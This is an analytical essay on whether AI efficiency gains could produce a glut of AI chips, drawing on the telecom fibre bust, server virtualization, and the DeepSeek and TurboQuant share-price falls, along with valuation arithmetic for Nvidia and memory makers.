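Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that new technology and new regulation together made forecasts highly uncertain. Money was also easy to borrow. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of fibre worldwide in two years, at a cost of $35 billion. By then one industry speaker was warning of lingering debt problems from some $250 billion in dubious loans.

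### How much fibre lay idle

The Deseret News put the share of fibre in use at only 5%. Merrill Lynch put it at less than 9%, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). These numbers make the glut look worse than it was. Digging the trench costs far more than the glass, so operators added spare strands while the ground was open, as Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains. Unlit fibre also can't carry anything until somebody pays for the equipment at each end. Qwest, one of the big network builders, said that lighting a fibre cost one to two times as much as laying it, according to Shread (2001), in *Telecom Shakeout, Part II*.

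Prices are better evidence of a glut than counts of unused fiber strands. The phone company IDT said the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million two years later. At the lower price, a seller would have needed almost seven times as many customers to earn the same revenue.

The consulting firm TeleChoice denied there was a glut. It studied 22 routes between the largest American cities and found 63% at or near capacity, eWeek reported. It thought operators could use up the dark fibre as early as 2004, according to Channel Futures (2001). That was far too optimistic. Companies laid comparatively little fibre for most of the next decade, and American installations didn't return to their 2000 level until about 2011, Communications of the ACM reports. Much of the old capacity was still dark even then.

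Traffic grew a lot while the fibre sat empty. At only 50% a year, it would have been about 58 times larger after ten years. The fibre stayed empty for so long partly because engineers kept finding ways to send more data through the strands already in use. Efficiency kept improving after the glut began, and it would keep improving in AI too.

### What happened to the equipment makers

Cisco, which makes the routers that direct internet traffic, had promised to buy large amounts of parts while they were scarce. Its revenue then fell 30% from one quarter to the next, to $4.7 billion in the three months to April 2001, and it took a $2.25 billion charge for inventory it didn't expect to sell. That charge was nearly half of the quarter's revenue, compared with about a tenth for Nvidia's 2025 charge for its H20 chips.

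Investors in these companies lost most of their money.

- Cisco's shares fell almost 90% between March 2000 and October 2002. Its yearly sales were back above their old peak by 2005, but its share price took until December 2025.
- Nortel stock worth $1,000 in September 2000 was worth $72 a year later.
- JDS Uniphase peaked at a market value of $181 billion in the summer of 2000. It lost $56 billion in its 2001 financial year, mostly by writing down companies it had bought with its own expensive shares.

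Optical shares started to slide in September 2000, about half a year before the industry's sales visibly slumped. Attendance at the trade show Hecht describes more than doubled in March 2001, and JDS Uniphase laid off about a fifth of its staff the next month.

WDM contributed to all this, but it's hard to blame it for most of the losses. The dot-com companies were failing, the United States went into recession in 2001, and firms in every industry cut IT spending. More than 60 telecom companies went bankrupt, including WorldCom, which had committed about $11 billion of accounting fraud. If operators had forecast traffic correctly and paid for their networks out of their own profits, WDM would probably have led to fewer new cables and a fairly ordinary slowdown.

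Debt also made the glut last longer. American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for about $4 billion between 2000 and 2004, according to an OECD estimate that Caslon Analytics quotes. An owner that paid 13 cents on the dollar could charge very little and still make money, so nobody else had a reason to build.

### One server doing the work of several

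Around 2000, most companies ran each program on its own server so that a crash in one wouldn't take down the others. As a result, the servers were mostly idle, often busy only 5 to 15% of the time. Server virtualization fixed this with software called a hypervisor, which makes one physical machine behave like several separate ones. Each virtual machine has its own operating system and can crash without affecting the rest. One server can therefore do the work of ten similar servers that are each 8% busy, and still be idle a fifth of the time.

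Server virtualization is the closest of the three cases to an AI efficiency gain. It was software that ran on machines customers already owned, and it could cut the hardware needed per task by a large factor. IBM had offered it on mainframes for decades, but VMware brought it to ordinary servers in 2001.

Virtualization spread slowly, though. In 2009 the research firm Gartner estimated that less than a fifth of the work on servers ran in virtual machines. Companies had to test each program and retrain their staff, and most waited until their old servers were due for replacement. As a result, the saving across the whole market was modest in any one year, even though each program that moved to a virtual machine needed far less hardware.

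Worldwide server revenue fell from about $53 billion in 2008 to $43 billion in 2009, according to the market research firm IDC, and the number of servers sold fell by about 19%. The financial crisis caused most of that drop, but revenue didn't pass its 2008 level until 2015, long after the recession had ended. Virtualization was probably one of the main reasons for the slow recovery, along with cheaper standard machines replacing expensive ones.

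Demand for servers then began growing again because of cloud computing, which virtualization had made possible. Amazon began renting out virtual machines in 2006. It could divide one server among many customers and charge them by the hour, so start-ups no longer had to buy their own. Amazon's cloud revenue reached about $8 billion in 2015 and $45 billion in 2020. By then the world was spending about $90 billion a year on servers.

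Eric Masanet and colleagues measured the net effect in a 2020 article in *Science*. Between 2010 and 2018, the work running in the world's data centres rose about 6.5-fold, while the number of virtual machines and other jobs per server rose fivefold, so the world needed about 1.3 times as many servers. If the saving had caused all the growth in use, the elasticity would be about 1.2. Smartphones, streaming video and the spread of the internet also raised use, so the true figure is lower.

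Chip makers did better than these numbers suggest, because a server that runs twenty virtual machines needs a more powerful processor and more memory than one that runs a single program. Intel's data-centre revenue rose from about $9 billion in 2010 to $23 billion in 2018. Companies that assembled servers did worse, partly because cloud companies designed their own and ordered them directly from manufacturers in Asia.

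### How AI compares

| | Ethereum mining | Optical fibre | Servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment saved per task | All of it | Most of the new cable | Up to about nine machines in ten |
| Time to spread | One day, on a date known in advance | A few years | More than a decade |
| Did use absorb the saving? | No, it couldn't | After about ten years | Yes, by the mid-2010s |
| Main borrowers | A few mining companies | Network operators | Few |

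None of these advances was both fast and unexpected. Ethereum's change took effect in a day, but its developers had announced the plan years before, so miners had time to stop buying cards and sell the ones they had. A new AI method might come without warning, so orders could fall more abruptly than they did in these three cases.

Crypto mining is a weaker guide to AI because mining income had a fixed limit and Ethereum's need for GPUs went to zero. No AI method removes the need for chips altogether, and the computing industry has usually found uses for cheaper calculation, as the long rise in its share of GDP shows. Data traffic and servers are better guides. In both, use eventually grew enough to bring back demand for equipment, but it took seven to ten years, and shareholders who had paid for fast growth couldn't easily wait that long.

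A glut of AI chips should clear faster than the glut of fibre did, because chips wear out and fall behind much sooner. Fibre lasts for decades, so operators in 2011 could still light strands laid in 2000. In 2023 Nvidia raised its estimate of the useful life of its own servers from three years to four or five. But surplus AI chips would be harder to sell than the graphics cards of cryptocurrency miners, who could sell to gamers waiting for prices to fall. Data-centre accelerators have hardly any buyers outside AI and scientific computing, so an owner with too many would have to rent or sell them within the same industry, probably when demand was weak.

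The companies that virtualized their servers paid for them out of ordinary budgets, and nobody had to sell in a hurry. The fibre operators had borrowed heavily, and their failures turned a slowdown into a collapse. AI is somewhere in between. Companies have issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing, roughly 2% of a year's US GDP. The $250 billion of dubious fibre loans in 2001 was about the same share, but the comparison is rough because that figure covers only loans that already looked bad. Lucent and Nortel also lent money to their own customers, much as Nvidia now guarantees some of its customers' payments.

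The largest chip buyers are in much better financial shape than WorldCom or Global Crossing, a fibre operator that failed with $12 billion of debt. Hyperscalers pay for chips mainly from their own cash flow, so they would probably respond to an efficiency shock as companies did to virtualization, by buying fewer machines for a few years. The neoclouds look more like the fibre operators. Even without a wave of bankruptcies, chip stocks could fall a long way if chip sales merely stayed flat, as server revenue did from 2008 to 2015.

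## What did chip stocks do when news of an efficiency gain arrived?

Chip stocks have fallen sharply twice since the start of 2025 on news of an efficiency gain. Nvidia lost 17% of its value in one day in January 2025, after DeepSeek released two cheap and capable models. Memory makers' shares dropped in March 2026, after Google publicized TurboQuant, a way to shrink a model's working memory. Both times, the research had been public for weeks or months before investors reacted, and the shares later rose far above their price before the drop. There is no sign that either efficiency gain led buyers to cut their chip orders.

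### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in late December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 GPUs, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million. The company rated V3 about level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best American models.

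Several methods produced the saving. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Its engineers also had the chips exchange data while calculating, so the chips spent little time waiting for each other.

Meta used about 31 million GPU hours to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, which came out five months later. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because Meta deliberately chose a plain dense design that was easier to train. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote a few days after Nvidia's fall that V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older. He argued that, at the usual pace of improvement, a model costing a third or a quarter as much was due around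 then. He had a commercial reason to play V3 down, but his argument fits the twofold to tenfold yearly gains that most researchers estimate.

The $5.6 million also leaves out many costs. DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes the cost of an early R1 model whose output was used to help train V3, and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs for a little under two months. At roughly $30,000 each, those GPUs would have cost about $60 million to buy. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on GPUs altogether. Many commentators that January compared the $5.6 million with the tens of billions that American companies were spending on data centres, but the first figure was the rent for one training run and the second included the cost of whole fleets of chips.

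DeepSeek then released R1, a reasoning model it built by training V3 further, on 20 January 2025. It later reported in *Nature* that this extra training cost $294,000. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60. Anyone could also download R1 and run it.

### Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025

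Investors didn't react to R1 straight away. Nvidia's shares closed at $137.71 on the last trading day before R1's release and at $147.22 three days after it. In between, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On Friday 24 January, Nvidia's shares slipped to $142.62.

Nvidia's shares closed at $118.42 on Monday, down 17%. The fall wiped out nearly $600 billion of its market value, the most any company had ever lost in a day. Broadcom also fell 17%, TSMC 13% and the main index of chip stocks 9%. Some companies that sell electricity to data centres fell even further, while Apple and the software company Salesforce rose. One would expect this pattern if investors were reacting to an efficiency gain, which could reduce demand for AI equipment and power but help companies that use AI.

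Over the weekend, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and an essay arguing against Nvidia had spread widely among investors. Jeffrey Emanuel, a Brooklyn blogger and former investment analyst, started writing it on Friday afternoon and had nearly 12,000 words by early Saturday, according to SemiWiki's *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, which reposts a MarketWatch article. The next day he saw that 35 people had read it. Then two well-known investors, Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant, shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers on X, according to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*.

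Besides the threat from DeepSeek, Emanuel expected Nvidia to lose business to chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, to start-ups with unusual chips, and to software that makes it easier to leave Nvidia. Traders don't seem to have acted on these other threats. Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs and would gain from a shift to such chips, fell as far as Nvidia did. Traders were probably reacting to the claim that AI would need less computing, which people had exaggerated as they repeated it. Bankless' *DeepSeek R1 & The Short Case For Nvidia Stock* (2025), an interview with Emanuel the day after the fall, introduces DeepSeek as matching GPT-4 at one forty-fifth of the cost.

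Buyers soon showed that they weren't cutting back. Within ten days Alphabet announced $75 billion of capital expenditure for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above 2024. Nvidia's shares regained 9% on the Tuesday but didn't pass their 24 January price until June. They dropped to $94 in April after President Trump announced new tariffs, so the slow recovery is weak evidence of how long investors worried about DeepSeek.

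Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2025 was 62% higher than a year earlier, and at the end of that month it became the first company worth $5 trillion. Some investors still thought the boom was excessive. According to Quartz, Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, attacked Nvidia as the symbol of an overbuilt industry. By 12 November 2026 the shares were back at $166.19, only 17% above their price before the DeepSeek fall, although quarterly revenue had nearly tripled.

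### How TurboQuant shrinks a model's working memory

TurboQuant compresses the key-value cache, the lists of numbers a model keeps for earlier tokens while it answers. It stores each number in about 3 bits instead of the usual 16.

Simple rounding works badly here because a few numbers in each list are much larger than the rest. The usual remedy is to store a scaling factor for every small block of numbers, but this adds one or two bits per number, which cancels part of the saving. TurboQuant avoids the scaling factors in two steps.

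1. It treats each list of numbers as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and rotates the arrow at random. Rotating all the arrows in the same way doesn't change their lengths or the angles between them, but it spreads any unusually large value across the whole list. The numbers then follow nearly the same bell-shaped pattern whatever the text was about, so a single rounding table, worked out in advance, suits them all.
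2. It spends one bit per number on the error left by the rounding. The model uses the cache to score how relevant each earlier token is, and ordinary rounding pushes those scores off in a consistent direction. The extra bit removes that bias.

A provider can apply all this to an existing model while it runs, without retraining it. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh and Mirrokni, 2026), the post that set off the fall in memory stocks, reported that the cache became at least six times smaller with no loss of accuracy in tests on fairly small open models.

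The underlying paper, *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025), more cautiously put the saving at more than fivefold. The researchers found no loss of quality at 3.5 bits per number and a slight loss at 2.5. Compared with 16 bits, those are savings of 4.6-fold and 6.4-fold, so sixfold is near the top of what the paper supports.

Shrinking the cache sixfold reduces total memory use by much less. A hypothetical server might use 60 gigabytes for a model's parameters and 40 for caches. TurboQuant would cut the caches to just under 7 gigabytes and the total from 100 to 67, a third less. Alternatively, the operator could keep the memory full and serve six times as many users. Press reports often missed the difference between the cache and total memory. Financial News' *Memory stocks such as Micron surge* (2026) described a cut of up to 83% in the memory a language model needs, but that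 figure applies only to the cache. The method also doesn't reduce the memory needed for training.

Compressing the cache wasn't a new idea either. Google's researchers compared TurboQuant with an earlier method for the same job, and DeepSeek-V3 had already shrunk its cache in a different way. The paper also proves that there isn't much left to gain from this kind of compression. On arbitrary data, the best possible method could cut TurboQuant's squared error by at most a factor of 2.7. Each extra bit cuts that error by a factor of four, so a perfect method would save only about 0.7 bits per number.

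### Memory stocks in late March 2026

Google published its post on Tuesday 24 March. On Wednesday shares in Micron fell 3.4% and those in the flash maker SanDisk fell 3.5%. On Thursday SK Hynix fell 6.2%, Samsung 4.7% and the Japanese flash maker Kioxia more than 6%, according to Financial News' *Only one-sixth the memory?* (2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, called the method "Google's DeepSeek", Quartz reported.

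On Friday 27 March, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest HBM makers, steadied, while those in Kioxia and other flash makers kept falling. Wallstreetcn's *After two consecutive days of sharp declines* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley saw little effect on demand for HBM and a greater threat to flash. Operators can move caches they aren't using to flash and bring them back later, so smaller caches could reduce how much flash they need. HBM is scarce, so they would probably use the space freed there to serve more users.

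Profit-taking could also explain the split more simply. Kioxia's shares had risen about 700% since the previous August, so its shareholders had the most profit to protect. The product categories also overlap, since Samsung is both the largest flash maker and an HBM maker. And Micron, the third HBM maker, had its worst day on Monday 30 March, when its shares fell nearly 10% to $321.80.

Micron's slide started well before Google's post. Its shares fell 30.3% between 19 and 30 March, beginning the day after it announced better results than analysts had expected. By midday on 25 March they were already about 20% below their high for the year (Khan, 2026, *Micron stock is slipping and Google may be to blame*). Roughly half of the fall therefore came before investors could have read the post. Khan also says Micron's offer to buy back $5.4 billion of its debt weighed on the shares that day, and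 Malik (2026), in *MU, SNDK, WDC, STX*, links the drop on 30 March to a wider sell-off in technology stocks.

The recovery began the next day. Micron gained nearly 5% on 31 March and almost 9% on 1 April, when it closed at $367.85. Financial News attributes the rebound partly to analysts who called the TurboQuant fears exaggerated, and partly to hopes that the war involving Iran would soon end.

By the morning of 16 November Micron was trading at about $735, more than double its price on 30 March. Since then a shortage had sharply raised memory prices, and demand for AI chips had kept growing. Neither has much to do with how well TurboQuant works. Quartz reported in March that the method was still a laboratory result that few companies were using, so its effect on memory demand had not yet appeared.

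### Why did prices move so late?

Nvidia fell a month after V3's training cost became public and a week after R1 did. Zandieh and colleagues posted the TurboQuant paper, which already contained the main result, in April 2025, eleven months before memory stocks fell in response. Both papers were free to read. If share prices quickly reflected all public information, neither drop should have happened when it did.

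Investors may have learned something new between the paper and the fall in chip stocks. This is plausible for DeepSeek, but the case is much weaker for TurboQuant. DeepSeek's cost for V3 was only the company's own figure, but R1 gave outsiders a reasoning model they could test, and the app's success showed that ordinary people would use it. Google's post about TurboQuant added publicity, a slightly higher number and a sign that a large company took the method seriously, but it didn't announce that Google had started using the method to save memory across its services.

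Limited attention explains the eleven months better. Fund managers are much more likely to read headlines than papers on vector quantization. *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001), by Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, describes a well-known precedent. In May 1998 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about experimental cancer drugs, and shares of EntreMed, the company with rights to them, rose from about $12 to $52 in one trading day. *Nature* and the *Times* had reported the same results five months earlier. Attention can also move prices for longer than a day or two, since EntreMed's shares stayed above $30 for weeks even though nobody had learned anything new about the drugs.

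Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, attributed the March fall mainly to profit-taking after a long rise. He thought TurboQuant had "added to the pressure" but was "evolutionary, not revolutionary", according to Quartz. Micron's earlier slide and Kioxia's long drop support his view. But profit-taking doesn't fully explain the fall. Every seller needs a buyer, so prices fall only if buyers also become less willing to pay, and profit-taking doesn't explain why that happened in the same week as the post.

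Or investors may have been rational. Much of a chip maker's value comes from growth years away, so a small rise in the chance that AI will need far fewer chips can justify a large fall in the share price. The price would recover as that chance receded, even if nobody had made a mistake. This fits DeepSeek fairly well, since the largest buyers raised their spending plans soon afterwards. It fits TurboQuant less well, because the chance had hardly changed since the paper came out. An investor who hadn't heard of the paper could still have rationally revised their estimate of that chance on reading the post, so this explanation overlaps with the one about attention.

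No single explanation covers both episodes. In January 2025, new evidence and attention probably both mattered. In March 2026, chip stocks seem to have been falling already when the news arrived, and attention determined when they reacted to it.

### Large falls with other causes

Falls of this size are common among chip stocks, and most of the recent ones had no clear link to efficiency.

| Date | Fall in share price | Explanations at the time |
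| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia 17% | DeepSeek's cheap models |
| 25 March 2026 | Micron 3.4% | TurboQuant; Micron's debt buyback |
| 30 March 2026 | Micron nearly 10% | TurboQuant; wider fall in technology shares |
| 5 November 2026 | Micron 17.5%, Nvidia about 9% | None clear |
| 12 November 2026 | Nvidia 4.3% | Its chief executive's resignation |
| 16 November 2026, mid-morning | Micron 5.6%, Nvidia 2.4% | Nvidia's leadership, a lawsuit, weaker forecasts, bond yields |

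Memory stocks also fell for a couple of days in early July 2026, when the news was about supply. Apple was reportedly talking to Chinese memory makers about cheaper chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung had announced plans to expand their factories quickly. Axios' *Why the memory chip boom is a problem* (2026) doubted that these headlines explained much of the fall, since other AI stocks dropped too. Extra supply and lower demand both push memory prices down, so you can't tell from a share price alone which one investors fear. High prices also encourage both, because customers look for new suppliers and engineers look for ways to use less memory.

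Micron's largest one-day fall in the table came on 5 November, when it closed at $656.39, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Shares Drop 17.5% as Chip and Storage Stocks Retreat* (2026). The main chip index was down more than 10% during trading that day. 每日经济新闻's *AI硬件产业链全线重挫 闪迪跌近20%* (2026) listed the losses without giving a reason. The cause is too uncertain for the day to count as evidence for or against an efficiency scare.

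A week later Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, president and director, with immediate effect. Nvidia's shares opened as much as 14% lower and closed down 4.3%. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026), AMD rose 5.9% and Broadcom 5.5% because investors thought they might take business from Nvidia. On 27 January 2025, by contrast, Broadcom fell along with Nvidia. "The demand for the chips is not going down," said Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management.

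That contrast makes rivals' share prices a useful test. Investors who expect less demand for compute sell all the suppliers, while those worried about one company often buy its competitors. But the test can't distinguish an efficiency gain from other threats to the whole industry, and several of those arrived together on 16 November. AMD and Broadcom lost their earlier gains, and chip stocks fell in New York, Seoul and Tokyo. International Business Times reported that SemiAnalysis had cut its forecast of spending on AI accelerators by about 28% for 2028 and 40% for 2030, citing weaker demand, tighter financing and more scrutiny from regulators. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was 5.13%, and high yields make profits that are years away worth less today.

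A US judge also let a proposed class action go ahead against the memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix, which the plaintiffs accuse of restricting the supply of DRAM to raise its price. DRAM prices had risen 500%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit*. If the plaintiffs are right, some of the shortage that protects these companies from an efficiency gain is artificial, but no court has yet decided whether the accusation is true.

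Nvidia fell more than 29% between the end of October and 20 November despite strong results, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). That is much more than it lost on the day of the DeepSeek fall, though it took three weeks. Micron had lost a third of its value in a month by 25 November, when *Micron Falls 7% as a Weaker DRAM Outlook and New Tariffs Hit* (Moadel, 2026) blamed a weaker forecast for memory prices and the threat of tariffs. Investors also sold memory stocks on 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development.

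### What two recoveries can prove

The recoveries show that chip stocks can fall sharply on efficiency news without staying down. Chip demand had not collapsed when prices dropped on 27 January 2025, and this soon became clear. The two cases also show that investors can react strongly to a method that has been public for months and saves less than the headlines suggest.

These two recoveries are weak evidence about the next scare, however. If each efficiency scare had an even chance of causing a lasting fall, two recoveries in a row would still happen a quarter of the time. Even if the chance of a lasting fall were 75%, two recoveries would happen about one time in sixteen.

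None of these cases was a true efficiency shock, either. V3 was roughly on the existing trend, and TurboQuant shrinks only part of the memory that a model uses, so buyers had little reason to change their plans. Chip stocks might not recover in the same way if a method cut the compute needed for every kind of task tenfold within a few months.

Financial News suggested that DeepSeek's efficiency led to many more AI services and so to the later rally in AI shares. That may be partly true, but neither share prices nor sales figures can show how much of the boom came from cheaper AI. Micron's rise is even less informative, because a shortage can double a memory maker's share price whether or not engineers are saving memory.

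A recovery can also come too late for some shareholders. A fund that aims for three times the daily move of chip stocks was down 31.6% during trading on 5 November, and it would need a 46% gain to recover. Investors who borrowed to buy shares may have to sell near the bottom.

The recoveries may have changed how investors will react next time. People who bought Nvidia on 27 January 2025 or Micron on 30 March 2026 had made a lot of money within a year, and others noticed. If more investors treat efficiency news as a chance to buy, prices could fall too little when an efficiency gain really does cut demand for chips, and the larger fall would come only when chip makers reported lower orders.

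## What do chip share prices assume, and how does a market price a risk of unknown date?

Nvidia's share price in early December 2026 can be justified without much more growth. If the company meets its own forecast for next year, an investor buying at that price could earn a 10% return even if profits halved the year after. At the price two months earlier, profits would have had to hold steady to give the same return. The price therefore already reflects some bad news, but it doesn't reveal how much of that concerns efficiency. When most of a company's value lies in future growth, even a 1.4% yearly chance of disaster can justify a 17% fall in its shares.

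### Working back from Nvidia's share price

If a company paid out all its profit, a shareholder's yearly return would be that profit as a percentage of the share price, plus the rate at which profits grow. Anyone who knows the price, the profit and the return investors want can therefore work out the growth they expect:

expected growth = required return − (profit ÷ price)

Ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02% on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Investors want a higher return for holding shares, and a common assumption is five points more, or about 10%. Nvidia's shares traded at $139.58 around noon that day, Faisal (2026) reports in *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%*. The company's adjusted profit was $2.68 a share in the October quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $10.72, so the shares cost about 13 times a year's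 profit, which is 7.7% of the price.

That leaves expected growth of 2.3% a year. Profits growing that slowly would shrink after inflation, which American consumers expect to be 3.5% over the coming year, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, 43% of its profit, and kept the rest to invest. Counting only the cash that reached shareholders, rather than all its profit, raises the expected growth to about 6.7% a year. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, because the money Nvidia keeps should earn something too.

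Both figures are far from the 75% revenue growth that Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028. A constant growth rate describes a company like this poorly, so it helps to treat the forecast year separately.

Nvidia's revenue should be about $424 billion this fiscal year if it meets its forecast for the last quarter. Growth of 75% would take that to $741 billion next year. Nvidia kept 56 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit in the October quarter. Expensive memory is squeezing its margins, so it might keep 53 cents next year. Its profit would then be about $393 billion, or $16.20 a share.

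An investor who pays $139 for an Nvidia share and wants a 10% return needs $153 a year later. The year's profit provides $16 of that, so the share has to be worth $137 by then. If profits grow 4% a year from then on, a share is worth 16.7 times the following year's profit, so a price of $137 requires a profit of $8.20 a share, half of what Nvidia would have earned the year before.

| Return that investors require | Profit per share needed the year after the forecast year | Change from the forecast year |
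| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $8.20 | 49% lower |
| 12% | $11.20 | 31% lower |
| 15% | $15.80 | 2% lower |

The answer depends heavily on the return investors require, which nobody can observe. In December they had good reasons to want a high one. Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, whom it had reinstated 11 days after he resigned. On 4 December the company delayed its quarterly filing and admitted a "material weakness" in its financial controls, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). An investor who requires a 15% return because of these problems may still expect Nvidia's profits to hold up.

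The shares had fallen almost 45% from their record of 6 October, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026), which puts the record at about $250. At that price and a required return of 10%, the same calculation gives a profit of $15.50 a share for the year after the forecast year, which is almost no fall. The record price was also about 28 times the yearly profit implied by the latest quarter. The October price therefore left almost no room for an efficiency shock.

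### SemiAnalysis cuts its forecast

SemiAnalysis became much more pessimistic over the same weeks. On 13 November it cut its forecast of accelerator spending, only 11 days after the previous version, and the cut weighed on chip stocks. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), from a chip industry newsletter, sets out the changes, and *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the figures for 2028 and 2030.

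| Year | New forecast of spending | Change from the previous forecast | Growth over the year before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $392 billion | Almost none | |
| 2027 | $627 billion | 19% lower | 60% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | 28% lower | 21% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | 41% lower | 5% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | 40% lower | 16% |

The cuts for 2027 to 2030 add up to about $1.6 trillion. Spending still grows every year, but in 2029 it barely does.

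SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of chip volume much less than its forecast of spending. For 2030, it lowered the total area of silicon in accelerators by only 15% and the amount of HBM by 12%. If buyers spend 40% less on 15% less silicon, they pay about 29% less per unit of area. Lower prices therefore account for roughly two-thirds of the 2030 spending cut, and lower volume for the rest. The effect is clearest at Broadcom, which SemiAnalysis expects to ship as many custom AI chips as before but earn 11% less from them between 2026 and 2030, because the memory inside them will be cheaper.

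For 2028, by contrast, lower volume explains most of the change in the forecast. SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for the amount of memory by 30%, slightly more than it cut its forecast for spending. It still expects the area of silicon to grow 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029.

These numbers don't look like the result of an efficiency shock, which would reduce demand for chips. SemiAnalysis gives three other causes, and the first two matter most. AI laboratories added new revenue more slowly in the third quarter, so SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of the compute they would add until their revenue could cover the cost. Lenders and shareholders also became more cautious about funding data centres, especially those without a hyperscaler as a customer. The third cause was the US midterm elections, after which 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity fell behind schedule. Cheaper requests could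 have contributed to the laboratories' slower revenue growth, but SemiAnalysis doesn't suggest this.

Most of the cut was to Nvidia's forecast. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue by 22% for 2027, 39% for 2028, 56% for 2029 and 66% for 2030. Its 2030 forecast for the whole industry fell by about $615 billion. If it raised its forecast for no other supplier, and measured Nvidia's revenue in the same way as total spending, Nvidia's forecast fell by no more than that. A 66% cut of that size would leave Nvidia with at most about $317 billion in 2030. The whole industry, Nvidia included, is selling $392 billion of accelerators this year. Nvidia might therefore sell little more in 2030 than it does now, which is close to what its December share price implies at a required return of 10%.

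Four days after the SemiAnalysis revision, Nvidia reported its October results and raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. Nvidia's forecast conflicts with SemiAnalysis's less than it seems to, because it covers only the next year and SemiAnalysis expects the main slowdown after that. The later years matter more to investors thinking about chip efficiency, since buyers have already ordered much of what they will install in 2027.

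### How wrong have forecasts been?

Most forecasts of AI chip sales since 2023 have been far too low. In May 2023 analysts expected Nvidia's revenue to be about $7 billion the next quarter. Nvidia forecast $11 billion and then took in $13.5 billion. In June 2023 AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, predicted that the market for AI accelerators in data centres would reach $150 billion in 2027. By December she had raised that to $400 billion. SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2027, after the cut, is $627 billion.

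The next year's forecasts were also low. In October 2024 Su predicted a $500 billion market in 2028, and SemiAnalysis now expects $758 billion. Goldman Sachs noted that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure to rise by about 20%, and it rose by more than 50% both times.

In August 2026, Nvidia first forecast 70% growth for fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected 45%, according to The Brussels Times' *Nvidia gains $360 billion in market value* (2026). Its shares rose more than 7% at the opening, and the company was worth over $5.4 trillion. By early December it was worth about $3.4 trillion, although it had since raised its forecast.

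Betting that the official forecasts were too low would have been very profitable during the long rise, but at a turning point forecasts are too high. In late 2000 Cisco told investors to expect sales growth of more than 50% for its financial year, but sales collapsed halfway through and growth for the year was 18%. Nvidia forecast revenue of $8.1 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2022 and got $6.7 billion, as demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners fell sharply. It had made that forecast only three months earlier, when it could see its own orders.

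Past forecasting errors are little help in predicting when such a turn will come. But they suggest that it will surprise forecasters, because analysts rely on what companies tell them, and companies base their forecasts on orders that customers can still change.

### Putting a price on an event that could come at any time

Investors may know that an event could destroy much of a company's value but not when it might happen. The usual way to model this risk is with a hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. With a constant hazard rate of 5%, the event has a 5% chance of happening next year, and the same chance in year ten if it hasn't happened by then.

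A shareholder's expected return then has three parts. The first is the year's profit divided by the price, D/V. The second is the growth of profits, g. The third is a loss, because each year there is a chance h of losing a share L of the value, which costs hL a year on average. Investors hold the shares only if all this adds up to the return they require, r:

D/V + g − hL = r

Solving for the price gives

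V = D / (r + hL − g)

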